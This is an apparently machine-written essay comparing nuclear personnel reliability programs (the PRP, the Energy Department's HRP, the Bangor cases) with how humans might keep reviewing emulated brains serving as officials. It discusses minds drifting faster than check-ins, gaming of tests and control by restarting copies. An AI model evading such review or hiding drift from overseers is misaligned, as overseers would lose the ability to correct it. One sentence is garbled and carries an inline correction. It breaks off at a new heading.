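# Continuous reliability review of emulated officials: lessons from nuclear personnel reliability programs and security clearances

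## Reliability review and the emulated official

Reliability review means checking repeatedly, throughout a person's service, whether that person is still fit for a post in which a failure could do great harm. Under the US Defense Department's long-running Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), for example, commanders certify people for nuclear weapons duties and keep reassessing them. Governments similarly review employees who hold security clearances, which allow access to secret information, and aviation regulators review the health of airline pilots.

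These institutions keep checking staff after appointment, because people change. An initial investigation describes someone only as they were at the time. Afterwards they may run up debts, start drinking, fall ill, resent a missed promotion or lose faith in the cause they signed up for. Colleagues notice some of these changes, but others show up only in bank statements or medical files, and some leave no visible sign.

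An emulated official would pose the same problem on a different scale. An emulation is a working software copy of a particular human brain, which should think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one, but several writers on advanced AI have discussed giving such copies important work, or even power. Because software can run fast, an emulated official might live through several years of work, argument and solitude in a single weekend, between two meetings with the biological humans accountable for the official's fitness.

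### What reviewers look for

"Fitness" covers four qualities. Competence is the ability to do the work. A missile officer, for example, has to know the launch procedures. Physical and mental health allow the officer to use that knowledge at four in the morning. Loyalty concerns whose interests the officer serves. Judgment is the ability to decide well when the rules conflict or don't cover the situation.

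People can have any of these qualities without the others. A spy inside an intelligence agency may be skilled, healthy and level-headed, and a devoted officer may be sliding into a depression that nobody has noticed. The qualities also require different kinds of evidence. An examiner can test competence with a written paper or a simulator, and a doctor can examine a body, but reviewers have to infer loyalty from indirect signs, such as unexplained money or undeclared foreign contacts, and judgment mainly from past conduct. A commander may therefore learn a lot about an officer's competence from high marks but almost nothing about the officer's loyalty.

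Selection before appointment is also a different job from review during service. Selectors compare strangers, and they can be strict because they can usually replace a doubtful candidate with the next one on the list. Reviewers face someone who already holds the post, knows the questions, has friends in the unit and may be hard to replace. But reviewers also have a record of daily conduct, which they can compare with the person they once approved. They search that record for drift, which is change in a mind's values, judgment or stability since someone last found it fit.

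Much of the writing on emulated humans concerns whom to select. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) discusses who should be emulated first and favors emulating a team of AI safety researchers at the same time, as a precaution against one copy going rogue. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a proposal to emulate particularly moral people, but cautions that the copy may turn out less moral than the original because its surroundings and abilities will be so different. A selection panel cannot settle this in advance, because it can assess the candidate only in the old surroundings and with the old abilities.

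### How a review goes wrong

A false positive is a fit person whom reviewers flag or remove, as when a commander takes a technician off duty over a harmless course of painkillers. A false negative is an unfit person whom reviewers pass, as when investigators renew the clearance of an analyst who is selling documents. A stricter threshold usually produces fewer false negatives and more false positives.

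How many of each they get also depends on the base rate, the share of the reviewed population that has the fault. If three of a laboratory's ten thousand employees are spies, the base rate of spying there is three in ten thousand. With a fault that rare, even a fairly accurate test will flag mostly innocent people.

Reviews can also fail while their records look fine. One way is gaming, in which the reviewers or the people under review produce a good result without the quality it should show, as when a crew passes its monthly test by sharing the answers. Another is erosion, in which a review gradually loses its purpose through neglect or the growth of procedure. For example, an office's clerks may chase missing signatures when nobody has talked to the people in the files for a year.

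### What a brain emulation would be

"Emulation" is a stricter term than "simulation". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes the distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches the original system's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at a chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which may match the writer's style and opinions very well. Asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will probably generate a plausible but invented answer, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that there was none.

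The distinction has practical consequences for an official. A model trained on a minister's speeches could answer routine questions in the minister's manner but make serious errors in a crisis unlike anything in the speeches, which is when the minister's judgment matters most.

Making an emulation would take three kinds of work. Researchers record the activity of living brains to learn how neurons behave. They then chemically fix a brain, slice or expand the tissue, image it finely enough to see synapses (the junctions between neurons), and trace the wiring into a map called a connectome. Finally, they build a computer model that runs on that map and connect it to a real or virtual body. Because the scan destroys the brain, reviewers who doubted an emulated official could not put the same questions to the living original. They could compare the emulation only with old records and other people's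 memories.

The operators of an emulated mind can pause it, save its state, copy it and restart it from an earlier save, none of which a personnel office can do to an employee. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, points out that testers could put copies of one saved person through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect the running software directly, to form a clear picture of that person's loyalties. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, likewise describes testing and retesting somebody from the same starting point. Unlike a human candidate, a restarted copy would not remember the previous test and so could not use that memory to game the next one.

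Operators could also change how fast the emulation runs. The speed ratio is the emulation's speed divided by that of a biological brain. At a speed ratio of ten, an emulated clerk finishes ten pages in the time the original would have taken to finish one. Subjective time is the time the emulation experiences, which equals calendar time multiplied by the speed ratio. A check-in is any occasion on which biological humans review the emulation's fitness. An official whose last check-in was in spring might, by summer, remember several more years of work.

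Estimates of how fast an emulation could run vary widely. Salamon imagines emulations running a hundred or a thousand times faster than people, given plenty of hardware. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a skeptical memo posted on LessWrong in 2026, estimates roughly one to five times human speed. It argues that a detailed emulation would need about 20,000 of today's AI chips, and that it could not run much faster because all the chips would have to exchange results after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. The memo also notes that a simplified 2024 simulation with as many neurons as a human brain ran at about 1/120 of real time. These figures apply to current chips and a biologically detailed model, so later designs may be faster, but they show that a very high speed ratio is an assumption. An emulation slower than its reviewers would be easier to watch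 than any human employee.

### Why some writers would trust one with power

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) gives two reasons for preferring emulations to other advanced AI. People have long experience of reasoning about other people, and could use the same empathy and guesswork to understand an emulated person, who could understand them in turn. An emulation should also inherit human motives and values, so nobody would have to design them from scratch. Salamon more loosely calls emulations "a relatively known quantity".

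*Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, a 2011 post to the Extropy mailing list, argues that societies already have many ways of keeping unreliable humans working together, and that police and markets could restrain emulations as they restrain people, though they could not restrain a single superintelligent machine. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imagined future in which some people reason similarly. AI systems descended from today's language models cause a series of disasters in the late 2030s, and governments halt the technology. Some people then take comfort in emulation because humanity has mostly managed human minds without catastrophe.

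Shulman comes closest to describing actual offices, with billions of copies of one saved state staffing a military, a bureaucracy and a police force, all with matching values. Joint teams of copies from two rival countries could inspect both territories and enforce a treaty that neither side would otherwise trust. He acknowledges that the same workforce could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

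The case has weak points, some of which its own proponents acknowledge. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* concedes that human values include aggression and the pursuit of power, and people may be unable to reason about a mind that runs much faster than theirs. The LessWrong memo doubts the premise altogether. It argues that engineers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain, and will have put far more effort into designing and testing the model. It adds that even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy in such unusual circumstances.

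The argument from track record seems to me-free observers and insiders alike to need one more qualification.

*(Correction: the one-sentence paragraph directly above is garbled and should be deleted. The section continues here.)*

The argument from track record is also limited because it draws on experience with people who sleep, age, depend on colleagues and live at the same pace as their supervisors. An emulated official might do none of these things. It is an open question whether the old methods of restraint would still work at a different pace, and much of the case for emulated officials depends on the answer.

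Shulman's way around this is to avoid long service. He acknowledges the fear that copies' values will change as their experiences differ, and proposes that each copy work for a short period before a fresh one from the same save replaces it. That would prevent drift, but the copies must accept deletion, and Salamon allows that moral objections might rule such systems out. Each replacement also lacks whatever its predecessor learned since the save. Operators could make a new save after a period of learning, as Shulman suggests for long tasks, but then someone has to judge whether the mind in the new save is still fit. A post that depends on remembering last year's negotiations would therefore still need reliability review.

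### Where brain emulation stands

Nobody has emulated a human brain, so any account of an emulated official is hypothetical. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped down to the synapse is about one cubic millimeter of cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it contains roughly 16,000 cells, and that proofreaders had fully checked 104 of the neurons. They also found that no method had yet recorded individual electrical spikes from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once.

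Work on smaller animals is further along. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. It contains over 166,000 neurons, making it the largest brain map to date by neuron count. Januszewski and Jain describe modeling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain as still out of reach. Researchers in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* expect a comparable map of the mouse to take another 10 to 15 years. Scientists have long had the full wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* but have failed to emulate the worm. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at the institute, takes this as evidence that wiring alone holds too little information.

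Eon Systems says it has gone further. In March, Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, announced that the company had combined the fly's wiring diagram with a very simple model of the neuron and used it to drive a simulated body, with 91 percent "behavior accuracy". Two weeks later, it emerged that another group had made a network based on a worm's wiring steer a digital fly's body, as described in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. Lifelike movement is therefore poor evidence that a model of the right animal's brain is controlling the body. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* criticizes the talk of an "upload" and calls for agreed definitions and tests of success. Anyone certifying an emulated official would need such tests first.

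The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and notes doubts about its feasibility and usefulness. Such a model could reproduce recorded activity without being an emulation in the strict sense.

Forecasts of human brain emulation depend on assumptions about AI. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says human emulation is probably a few decades away. The LessWrong memo predicts that AI matching people across the board will arrive first. It says such AI could then bring emulation within reach, though this might take a year or more because tissue still has to be fixed, sliced and scanned at the speed of chemistry.

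The hardest missing piece is the ability to learn, and an official could not do the job without it. According to the memo, most present models hold the strengths of their synapses fixed, so they cannot learn or form new memories. An emulation that learned by slightly wrong rules might resemble the original at first and then diverge in mood, learning and personality, much as a person does under long exposure to a drug. Reviewers who noticed such a change would have to work out whether the person had drifted, as anyone might after years in office, or whether the copy had been faulty from the start.

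## How the nuclear Personnel Reliability Program works

The Personnel Reliability Program covers American service members, civilian employees and contractors whose jobs could let them launch, damage or tamper with a nuclear weapon. Its rules are in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual that binds all the armed services. The Department of the Air Force, which operates the land-based missiles, reprints that text with its own additions in *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024). The two manuals are detailed enough to trace how the program would apply to a newly commissioned lieutenant whom the Air Force has assigned to a missile crew, the small team that would carry out an order to launch.

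### Critical and controlled positions

The lieutenant enters the program because of her job. The Department of Defense divides nuclear jobs into critical and controlled positions, and defines both using the terms "access" and "technical knowledge". "Access" means the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, one of its critical components or the materials that control its use. "Technical knowledge" means knowing enough to deliberately arm, disable or otherwise act on a weapon in a way that normal monitoring might miss.

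People in critical positions have both access to nuclear weapons and technical knowledge of them, can directly or indirectly cause a launch, or control launch codes and messages. They include missile crews, bomber crews, and the bomb-disposal technicians who would make a damaged weapon safe. People in controlled positions have access without the technical knowledge, control entry to weapons areas, or serve as armed guards for weapons. A crane operator who lifts warheads, for example, is in a controlled position. Clerks and cooks in the same unit are normally outside the program, as are visitors accompanied by a certified escort who could recognize an unauthorized act.

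Critical positions require eligibility for a Top Secret clearance and controlled positions only for Secret, but the reliability standards are otherwise the same. Commanders must review their positions every year and keep them to the minimum the mission needs, which also limits how many people they have to watch.

### Who decides

The certifying official, normally the lieutenant's squadron commander, decides whether she is reliable. The department calls the program "the commander's program" and holds the commander solely accountable for the decision. It also expects certifying officials to have enough personal contact with their people to keep evaluating them, so a distant headquarters could not do the job from files.

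The reviewing official is at least one level above the certifying official. For the lieutenant, that might be the group commander. This officer screens and certifies the squadron commander before the commander may certify anyone else, and later reviews every decertification. The Department of the Air Force bars one person from holding both roles for the same unit.

The competent medical authority is a doctor or other qualified clinician, such as a nurse practitioner, who has special training in the program. This clinician alone determines which medical facts bear on reliability and passes them, with a recommendation, to the commander, who makes the decision.

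Under this arrangement, a commander can sometimes act on a medical concern without learning the cause. For instance, a certified person who has been sexually assaulted may report it confidentially. If the assault is affecting her work, the medical authority can advise the commander to suspend her without revealing that she was assaulted.

The decision belongs to one commander, who sees the lieutenant at work and can notice if she changes. But the same commander has to fill the crew roster, which is a reason to keep her on duty. The reviewing official is a weak check on that conflict of interest, because the rules require a review of every removal but not of every decision to keep someone on duty.

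### From investigation to certification

The Air Force starts screening the lieutenant before she reaches her base. A commander at the academy or officer training program where she earned her commission first checks her against the reliability program's standards, normally within 60 days of learning of the assignment. Staff there must then keep watching her until she arrives at the base and tell her new commander about anything that might affect her reliability.

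Before certifying a candidate, the squadron commander at a missile base needs a completed background investigation. For a critical position, the investigation must have closed within the past five years, unless she has entered the newer system of continuous checks or signed a new security questionnaire in that time. If the investigation is unfinished, the commander may grant interim certification under certain conditions. Entry controllers then know that her status is provisional, and she may not form a two-person team with someone whose certification is also interim. These teams exist so that one person can stop the other, and the rule prevents two people who haven't been fully checked from being each other's only safeguard.

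Medical staff next read her health records in full, including dental records, because the first check took place at a commissioning source. If the records don't contain enough information to support a judgment, the medical authority examines her and adds a mental health consultation if there is reason for one. The commander reviews her personnel file and any other local information about her conduct.

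The commander then interviews her in person, and must do so separately from the routine briefing for newcomers. The commander explains the standards and the importance of the work, and tells her that she must report her own problems and that her colleagues will be watching for them too. She also takes a drug test, which the Air Force allows up to 30 duty days before or after a first certification, so she could start work before anyone has her result.

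The department's qualifying criteria are broad. She must be:

- dependable, mentally alert and technically proficient for her duties;
- flexible when working conditions change, including in emergencies;
- socially well adjusted and emotionally stable, with integrity, sound judgment and allegiance to the United States;
- positive in her attitude toward nuclear weapons duty.

These criteria cover competence, health, loyalty and judgment, but the program also requires a positive attitude. A healthy, skilled and honest officer who had come to doubt the morality of nuclear weapons might still fail that requirement.

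To apply the criteria, commanders consider nine areas: personal conduct, mental and emotional disorders, money, crime, drugs, alcohol, sexual harassment and assault, security violations, and misuse of computer systems. For each, the Department of Defense lists warning signs and circumstances that may excuse them. The warning signs for money include unpaid debts and unexplained wealth. Commanders may be more lenient if the debts followed a divorce or a medical emergency, or if the person has made an honest effort to repay. The final decision is based on what the department calls "an overall common sense judgment".

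Some findings require the commander to disqualify a person. They include drug dealing, a severe substance use disorder, failure to complete treatment for an alcohol use disorder, loss of the security clearance, and any past use of a drug that could cause flashbacks. They also include the certifying official's loss of confidence in the person's reliability, so the commander's own judgment is enough to disqualify someone. This lets a commander act on a well-founded concern that fits no other category, but the lieutenant would find such a judgment hard to rebut, whereas she could more easily disprove a debt.

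### Continuous evaluation

The lieutenant's certification has no expiry date; it lasts while she performs nuclear duties and lapses when she moves to a job outside the program. The commander must observe her behavior and performance frequently and consistently, on and off duty, instead of renewing the certification at intervals. Since no commander can watch a whole squadron, the department considers all observations together, including those of her peers, and requires that together they be detailed enough for a thorough evaluation.

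Much of this information must come from the lieutenant herself. The Department of the Air Force requires her to report anything that could harm her reliability, performance or safety on duty. Before medical staff treat her, she must tell them she is in the program. She must also report relevant treatment she receives elsewhere, even by video call. If a clinician prescribes a sedating or psychoactive drug that could impair her decisions, her commander must know before she next performs nuclear duties.

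She also has to report on others. If her crew partner starts arriving exhausted and talking about gambling losses, she must tell a supervisor, the commander or the unit's program administrator. Keeping quiet may cast doubt on her own reliability. Supervisors, security staff and military investigators must also pass on what they learn.

This duty requires people to report evidence that could lead to them or their friends losing a job. The Air Force tries to reduce the fear of reporting by treating removal as neither a punishment nor grounds for discipline, and by telling commanders not to use the program to get rid of mediocre staff. But decertification still goes on the permanent record, so an officer who fears it has a motive to hide a drinking problem, and a crew partner who likes her has a motive to help her hide it.

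Some checks do not depend on anyone's candor. Military members of the program take a drug test every calendar year. The Department of Defense also requires that everyone in the program be reinvestigated every five years, though the Air Force now meets this requirement through continuous vetting, with an updated security questionnaire every five years. Holders of designated command-and-control posts, such as people who work with the codes that authenticate launch orders, face random polygraph examinations on counterintelligence matters. How well polygraphs detect spies is much disputed.

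None of these scheduled checks tests the lieutenant's judgment directly. If she becomes reckless without breaking a law, taking a drug or running up debts, the program depends on someone near her noticing and reporting it.

### Suspension, removal and return

Suppose police arrest the lieutenant for drunk driving. An alcohol-related incident requires at least a suspension, which takes her off nuclear duties without starting the removal process. Others may recommend a suspension, but only the certifying official can order one. The commander must tell the lieutenant and her supervisor why she was suspended.

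An Air Force commander can suspend someone for up to three months at first, then extend the suspension in three-month steps to a total of one year. During that time, the commander consults the medical authority or looks into the incident, and the suspended person may enter treatment. The commander may return the person to duty as soon as the problem is gone or no longer threatens their reliability. If it persists, the commander must finish decertifying them before the suspension reaches one year.

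If the commander concludes that she no longer meets the standards, the process runs as follows:

1. Within 15 working days of that decision, the commander gives her the reasons in writing and tells her that the reviewing official will examine the case.
2. The reviewing official may ask the commander, the medical authority, personnel staff or the lieutenant for more information.
3. After completing the review, the reviewing official has 15 working days to tell the lieutenant and the commander the result.
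4. If the reviewing official agrees, she loses her nuclear position and the decision enters her permanent record. If not, the Air Force destroys the case file.

The service also counts her in an annual return to the Pentagon, which breaks down decertifications by cause.

She can return only if the reason for her removal no longer exists. The Department of Defense leaves that decision to the head of the service or agency, who ranks well above the officers who removed her. She would also have to pass the initial screening again. After an alcohol use disorder, she must first complete intensive treatment, strictly follow an aftercare program for a year, and receive a favorable prognosis after a psychological evaluation.

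In the Air Force, a person removed from the program may ask for reconsideration herself, with supporting evidence. Her request goes up the chain of command with recommendations from the certifying and reviewing officials, including those who may have removed her. There is no hearing before an independent judge, so she must persuade other officers in the same chain to correct any mistake the commander made.

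### People whom nobody routinely observes

Continuous evaluation requires someone to observe the person being evaluated, but some people, such as reservists who spend most of their time in civilian jobs, may not be under routine observation. The department therefore has a separate rule for them, which is partly prospective and partly retrospective.

The forward-looking part covers people whose normal duties keep them out of their commander's sight, but not those on ordinary leave or temporary duty elsewhere. The certifying official must maintain an "equivalent level of confidence" in these people's reliability, meaning as much confidence as routine observation would give. To do so, the official writes a plan for each person that specifies which additional checks will replace observation.

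The commander cannot decide alone to make this exception and leave someone unobserved. Each service sets up its own approval process and may delegate the authority to a single official, who must be at least a one-star general or admiral or a civilian of similar rank. The Air Force gives it to its deputy chief of staff for strategic deterrence and nuclear integration. A Pentagon office also reviews every exception each year.

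The backward-looking part covers any period in which a certified person was not under continuing evaluation. The certifying official must make sure that the person's reliability during that time met the program's standards, and must use additional means sufficient to help establish this. The Department of Defense gives these examples:

- another personal interview;
- a periodic review of medical records;
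- additional drug screening;
- contact with a reservist's civilian employer or with a previous supervisor;
- a review of service or personnel records;
- periodic checks of criminal records and history;
- credit checks.

Members of the program must agree to let officials see such records, including those about their lives off duty.

The Air Force applies the general rule through specific day limits. If deployment, temporary duty or leave puts the lieutenant beyond continuing evaluation for more than 60 calendar days, staff must screen her health and personnel records back to the start of the absence before she resumes work. Her commander must also interview her and document both steps. For most reservists, the limit is 75 days without nuclear duty or training. Their unit then takes them off nuclear duties and notifies the people who control entry to the weapons area. Neither the lieutenant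 nor the reservists need a new certification afterwards.

The department does not define how much checking is enough for equivalent confidence, and the listed checks are unlikely to reveal everything a good supervisor would notice. An interview gives the lieutenant's own account, and a drug screen may miss use that ended weeks earlier. The other checks work only if the problem came to the attention of a doctor, an employer, a police officer or a lender, so they might not show that she spent three months alone growing bitter toward her country.

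The rule is still a reasonable compromise for people. Most absences are short compared with a career, and someone away from the unit usually lives among relatives, colleagues and neighbors who would notice a serious change, while a reservist's employer may see more of the reservist than any commander does.

Both halves of this compromise would be harder to apply to an emulated official. At a speed ratio of 100, the Air Force's 60 calendar days would contain more than 16 years of subjective time. If the limit counted subjective days instead, the official would reach it in about 14 hours. An emulation working alone at that speed might also have no employer, doctor or bank operating at the same speed, so reviewers might have little to check except the official's own account and any logs the operators had kept. The principle behind the rule would still apply. Reviewers would be responsible for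 the whole unobserved period as well as for the official's condition on the day of the check-in.

### The Energy Department's yearly recertification

The Department of Energy, which builds and maintains the warheads, runs a parallel program for its own employees and contractors. Its regulation, *Human Reliability Program* (2004, since amended several times), requires certification for anyone who works on nuclear explosives or has access to the most sensitive quantities of weapon-usable nuclear material. Like the lieutenant, these people must report their own problems and those of their colleagues. But their certification expires, and they must be recertified at least every 12 months.

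Each recertification has four parts. A supervisor reviews the person's conduct from personal knowledge. A doctor carries out a medical assessment, which includes an interview with a psychologist every year and a standard psychological test every third year. A manager considers those results together with the results of random drug and alcohol tests, and a security specialist reviews the personnel security file. If only the security review is unfinished at the deadline, the certifying official may recertify the person while it continues.

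The program also responds to much shorter absences than the Air Force does. After five consecutive days of sick leave, an employee must see a program doctor or psychologist in person before returning to normal duties. Random tests are unannounced, and failing to appear within two hours counts as a refusal. Supervisors who reasonably believe that someone is unreliable must take that person off duty immediately, whereas in the military program only the certifying official can order a suspension.

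The Department of Energy tells its officials to resolve any doubt about eligibility against the individual, accepting that some reliable people will be excluded so that fewer unreliable ones stay. Temporary removal alone is not a reason to cut someone's pay, and a person facing permanent removal gets more formal protection than the lieutenant would. The employee has 20 working days to ask the site manager to reconsider or to request a hearing before an administrative judge. At the hearing, the employee can bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses. Either side can then appeal to an under secretary.

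The hearing is hard to win, though. The employee has to show that the decision was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify recertification. The judge must resolve doubts against the employee and may not consider evidence of reform since the manager's decision. The Energy Department is more forgiving of past drug use than the military program. It accepts people who last took a hallucinogen more than five years ago and have had no flashbacks, while the military program excludes for life anyone who has used a drug that could cause flashbacks.

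Yearly recertification requires several people to look at each file even when nobody has complained. In the military program, an officer who draws no attention and has an inattentive commander could go much longer without a full reassessment. But an annual deadline can weaken over time, and we can't tell from the regulations alone which program finds more unfit people.

Neither department changed its reliability standards in 2025 or the first half of 2026. In July 2026, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the Pentagon's list of manuals under its new name, the Department of War, still showed the 2015 manual with its fourth set of amendments, from May 2022, which only updated references and office names. The stated aim of the Air Force's 2024 version was to simplify the process for commanders, after the service's program had earlier grown beyond its purpose.

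The Energy Department moved to put an expiry date on its Human Reliability Program regulation. Its rule *Zero Based Regulating* (2026), published on May 29 under a presidential order, added such dates to 28 sets of regulations. Most would lapse after one year, but the department gave the program's regulation five because of the program's role in protecting staff, facilities and nuclear material. The rule was to take effect on July 13, 2026, unless significant objections led the department to withdraw it. The program's regulation would then expire in July 2031 unless the energy secretary extended it, for up to five years at a time.

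## Decertifications and the killings at Bangor, 1975 to 1990

Between 1975 and 1990, commanders decertified about 66,000 people from the Personnel Reliability Program. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, compiled the figures from the Pentagon's annual returns. Abrams, a physician at Stanford University, wanted to know how many unstable people were handling nuclear weapons. These are his totals for selected years:

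| Year | People in the program | Decertified | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1989 | 76,588 | 2,392 | 3.1% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

The program shrank by almost half. Abrams attributes this to fewer weapons, merged storage sites, and automated surveillance that did some of the guards' work. The decertification rate stayed between 4.2 and 5.0 percent until 1983, dropped by about a quarter in one year, and then settled near 3 percent.

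Over the whole period, commanders gave these reasons for removing people:

- drug abuse, 30 percent;
- mental, physical or character traits that would make someone unreliable, 20 percent;
- courts-martial, serious convictions or contempt for the law, 16 percent;
- poor attitude or lack of motivation, 15 percent;
- alcohol abuse, 11 percent;
- negligence on duty, 8 percent.

### Why the rate fell

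Abrams attributes the falling rate mostly to the drug tests and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981. Fewer members may have been taking drugs, and better screening may have kept unsuitable people out. The rate could also have fallen because commanders were monitoring members less closely, but Abrams found no evidence of this.

The evidence on drugs supports him. In a 1980 survey, nearly 40 percent of service members aged 18 to 25 said they had used drugs in the previous month. By 1985 the figure was about 14 percent. Decertifications for drug abuse fell over the period, while those for alcohol abuse rose. It also makes sense that the overall rate took two years to drop, since a new testing program will catch many existing users before it deters others.

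Drug testing probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because removals for psychiatric and behavioral problems also fell, from roughly ten per thousand members in 1975 to eight in 1990. Their share of all decertifications rose slightly over the same period, from about 24 percent to 27 percent. Yet Abrams reports that psychiatric disorders in the military had, if anything, become more common in the late 1980s. These removals had also become easier, because a certifying official no longer needed a doctor to confirm that someone's behavior was aberrant.

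Supervisors may therefore have been noticing less, but the evidence is weak. It rests on two years' figures, and better screening or the loss of guards could have had the same effect. Junior personnel reported more trouble from drug use than their seniors, so if many of the departing guards were junior, the people who remained would have had fewer problems however well commanders watched them.

Surveys measured drug use separately from the commanders' decisions, but nobody had a comparable measure of poor judgment or instability among the program's members. The decertification rate for those faults depends on both how common they were and how well commanders spotted them, and the returns don't show how much each contributed.

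### What 1,900 removals can show

The 1990 figures do not justify Abrams's conclusion that there were "at least 1,900 unstable individuals" in the nuclear forces at any one time.

The 1,900 removals took place over a year. The number of unfit people serving on a given day depends on how long each kept working after becoming unfit. If commanders took three months on average to remove them, there would have been about 475 at a time, and if they took two years, about 3,800. Abrams's number is right only if the average delay was one year, and nobody had measured the delay. The total also includes people removed for negligence or a poor attitude. Only about 500 of the 1,900 had psychiatric or behavioral problems.

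The count of decertifications also omits unfit people whom commanders missed and includes fit people whom they removed by mistake. Suppose that 2,000 of the program's members were unfit, and that commanders removed 1,800 of them along with 100 fit members. The annual return would show 1,900 decertifications. It would show the same number if 6,000 members were unfit and commanders removed 1,200 of them along with 700 fit members, but 4,800 unfit people would then still be at work instead of 200. Abrams may have been right that there were thousands, but he could not have learned it from the returns.

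Navy officials drew the opposite conclusion from similar figures. Sauter reported in *Navy eyes evaluations for nuclear clearances*, a Washington Times article, that 436 of the 25,340 people in the Navy's program had lost their clearances in 1988, 109 of them over drugs. The officials argued that failures were rare because fewer than 2 percent had proved unstable. This figure, too, counts only the people the Navy caught. If it measures the same thing as Abrams's figure, the other services removed about 3.2 percent of their people that year, nearly twice the Navy's rate. The difference may be because sailors were more stable or because the Navy was slower to notice problems.

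Evidence on wrongful removals is scarcer, and the best of it is much more recent. *Defense Nuclear Enterprise*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the Air Force reconsidered 3,167 security staff in early 2016 after earlier decertifying them or turning them down for the program. It found that 2,628 of them (83 percent) could now qualify. They were not all false positives, because some had recovered from medical problems and others had conditions that the rules no longer counted against them. The Air Force also had a reason to be lenient, because it was having trouble finding enough qualified guards. Still, the result suggests that a past removal is poor evidence that someone is unfit today.

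### Four cases at one base

The Bangor submarine base in Washington State was the home port of Trident submarines, which carry nuclear missiles. According to Abrams, 1,024 of its roughly 5,000 service members were in the reliability program and were responsible for about 1,700 nuclear weapons. In just over a year, a Marine from the base killed himself on guard duty, and police linked seven killings to three Navy men with ties to the base.

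Lance Corporal Patrick Jelly, 18, shot himself in a guard tower on January 14, 1989. He had been behaving strangely for weeks. Fellow Marines had heard him talk about suicide and claim to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam, and he had pierced his arms with a needle and thread. Sauter, citing Navy documents, adds that Jelly had put a string noose around his neck, loaded his rifle improperly on guard and claimed to have murdered someone. Apparently none of this reached the officials who ran the program at the base, and he went on guarding warheads. Abrams says a report would have led to his decertification.

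Tommy Metcalf, a fire-control technician on the submarine USS Alaska, was one of the crew members who would carry out an order to launch its missiles. On July 1, 1989, police found Raymond and Evelyn Sawyer, an elderly couple, suffocated in the motor home they had advertised for sale. The Seattle Times' *Guilty Plea Nets Life Sentence For Murder Of Elderly Couple* (1990) reported that Metcalf pleaded guilty to both murders, without admitting to committing them, and received life in prison without parole. Before he joined the Navy, he had been a prime suspect in the unsolved killing of his girlfriend, but he passed the background check because police had never arrested or charged him. The Navy reviewed his records after the murders and reportedly found nothing wrong with the screening.

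In August 1989, police arrested Commander William Pawlyk after he stabbed a man and a woman to death. He had served for five years on a nuclear submarine and, according to Abrams, had held a command at Bangor. But by then he was leading a reserve unit in Portland, Oregon. Abrams says Pawlyk had been certified but doesn't say whether he still held nuclear duties, so we can learn least about continuous evaluation from his case.

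Shyam Drizpaul was a fire-control technician on another Trident submarine, the USS Michigan. Investigators believe he shot two crewmates in their barracks late on January 15, 1990. The Seattle Times' *Officials Seek Motive In Shooting Rampage* (1990) gives the Navy's account of the following hours. At 2:45 a.m., security officers stopped him at the base gate for suspected drunk driving, confiscated a pistol, held him for two hours and handed him over to his submarine's duty officer. The duty officer saw nothing unusual in his behavior and took him back to the barracks, where nobody had yet found the bodies. Later that morning, police believe, he killed a pawnshop clerk and wounded her brother while trying to get another gun. He then drove south and killed himself in a motel.

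Drizpaul apparently had no disciplinary record. But the Navy later learned that other sailors knew he drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to be a trained assassin. His superiors had heard none of it, which Admiral Charles Larson, the head of US Pacific Command, called "a significant lapse in security".

Drizpaul's relatives rejected the official account of the killings. Stars and Stripes (1990) reported that they had hired Larry Scruggs, who raised the possibility of espionage but would not give Navy investigators his sources. A lawyer for the family claimed that Drizpaul had himself been murdered. Even if that were true, it would not explain why nobody had told his superiors about the gun and the drinking.

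Recent reviews of the four men had found nothing that might have led to their decertification. People who worked or lived with Jelly or Drizpaul knew about the warning signs. Closer attention by colleagues at Bangor might not have helped with Metcalf, because the most worrying thing about him was a suspicion civilian police had never been able to prove.

The cases look clearer in hindsight than they would have at the time. Nobody counted how many other young men at the base drank too much and boasted about violence but never hurt anyone. If commanders had removed all of them, they might have stopped Drizpaul, but they would also have removed many men who were not dangerous. The Navy pointed out that nobody in the program had ever sabotaged, stolen or tried to fire a nuclear weapon without authority. That record is a better measure of the program's main purpose than the number of murders.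 But it was not due only to the reliability program, since the Navy also had safeguards that stopped any one person from launching a weapon.

### What GAO found in 1992

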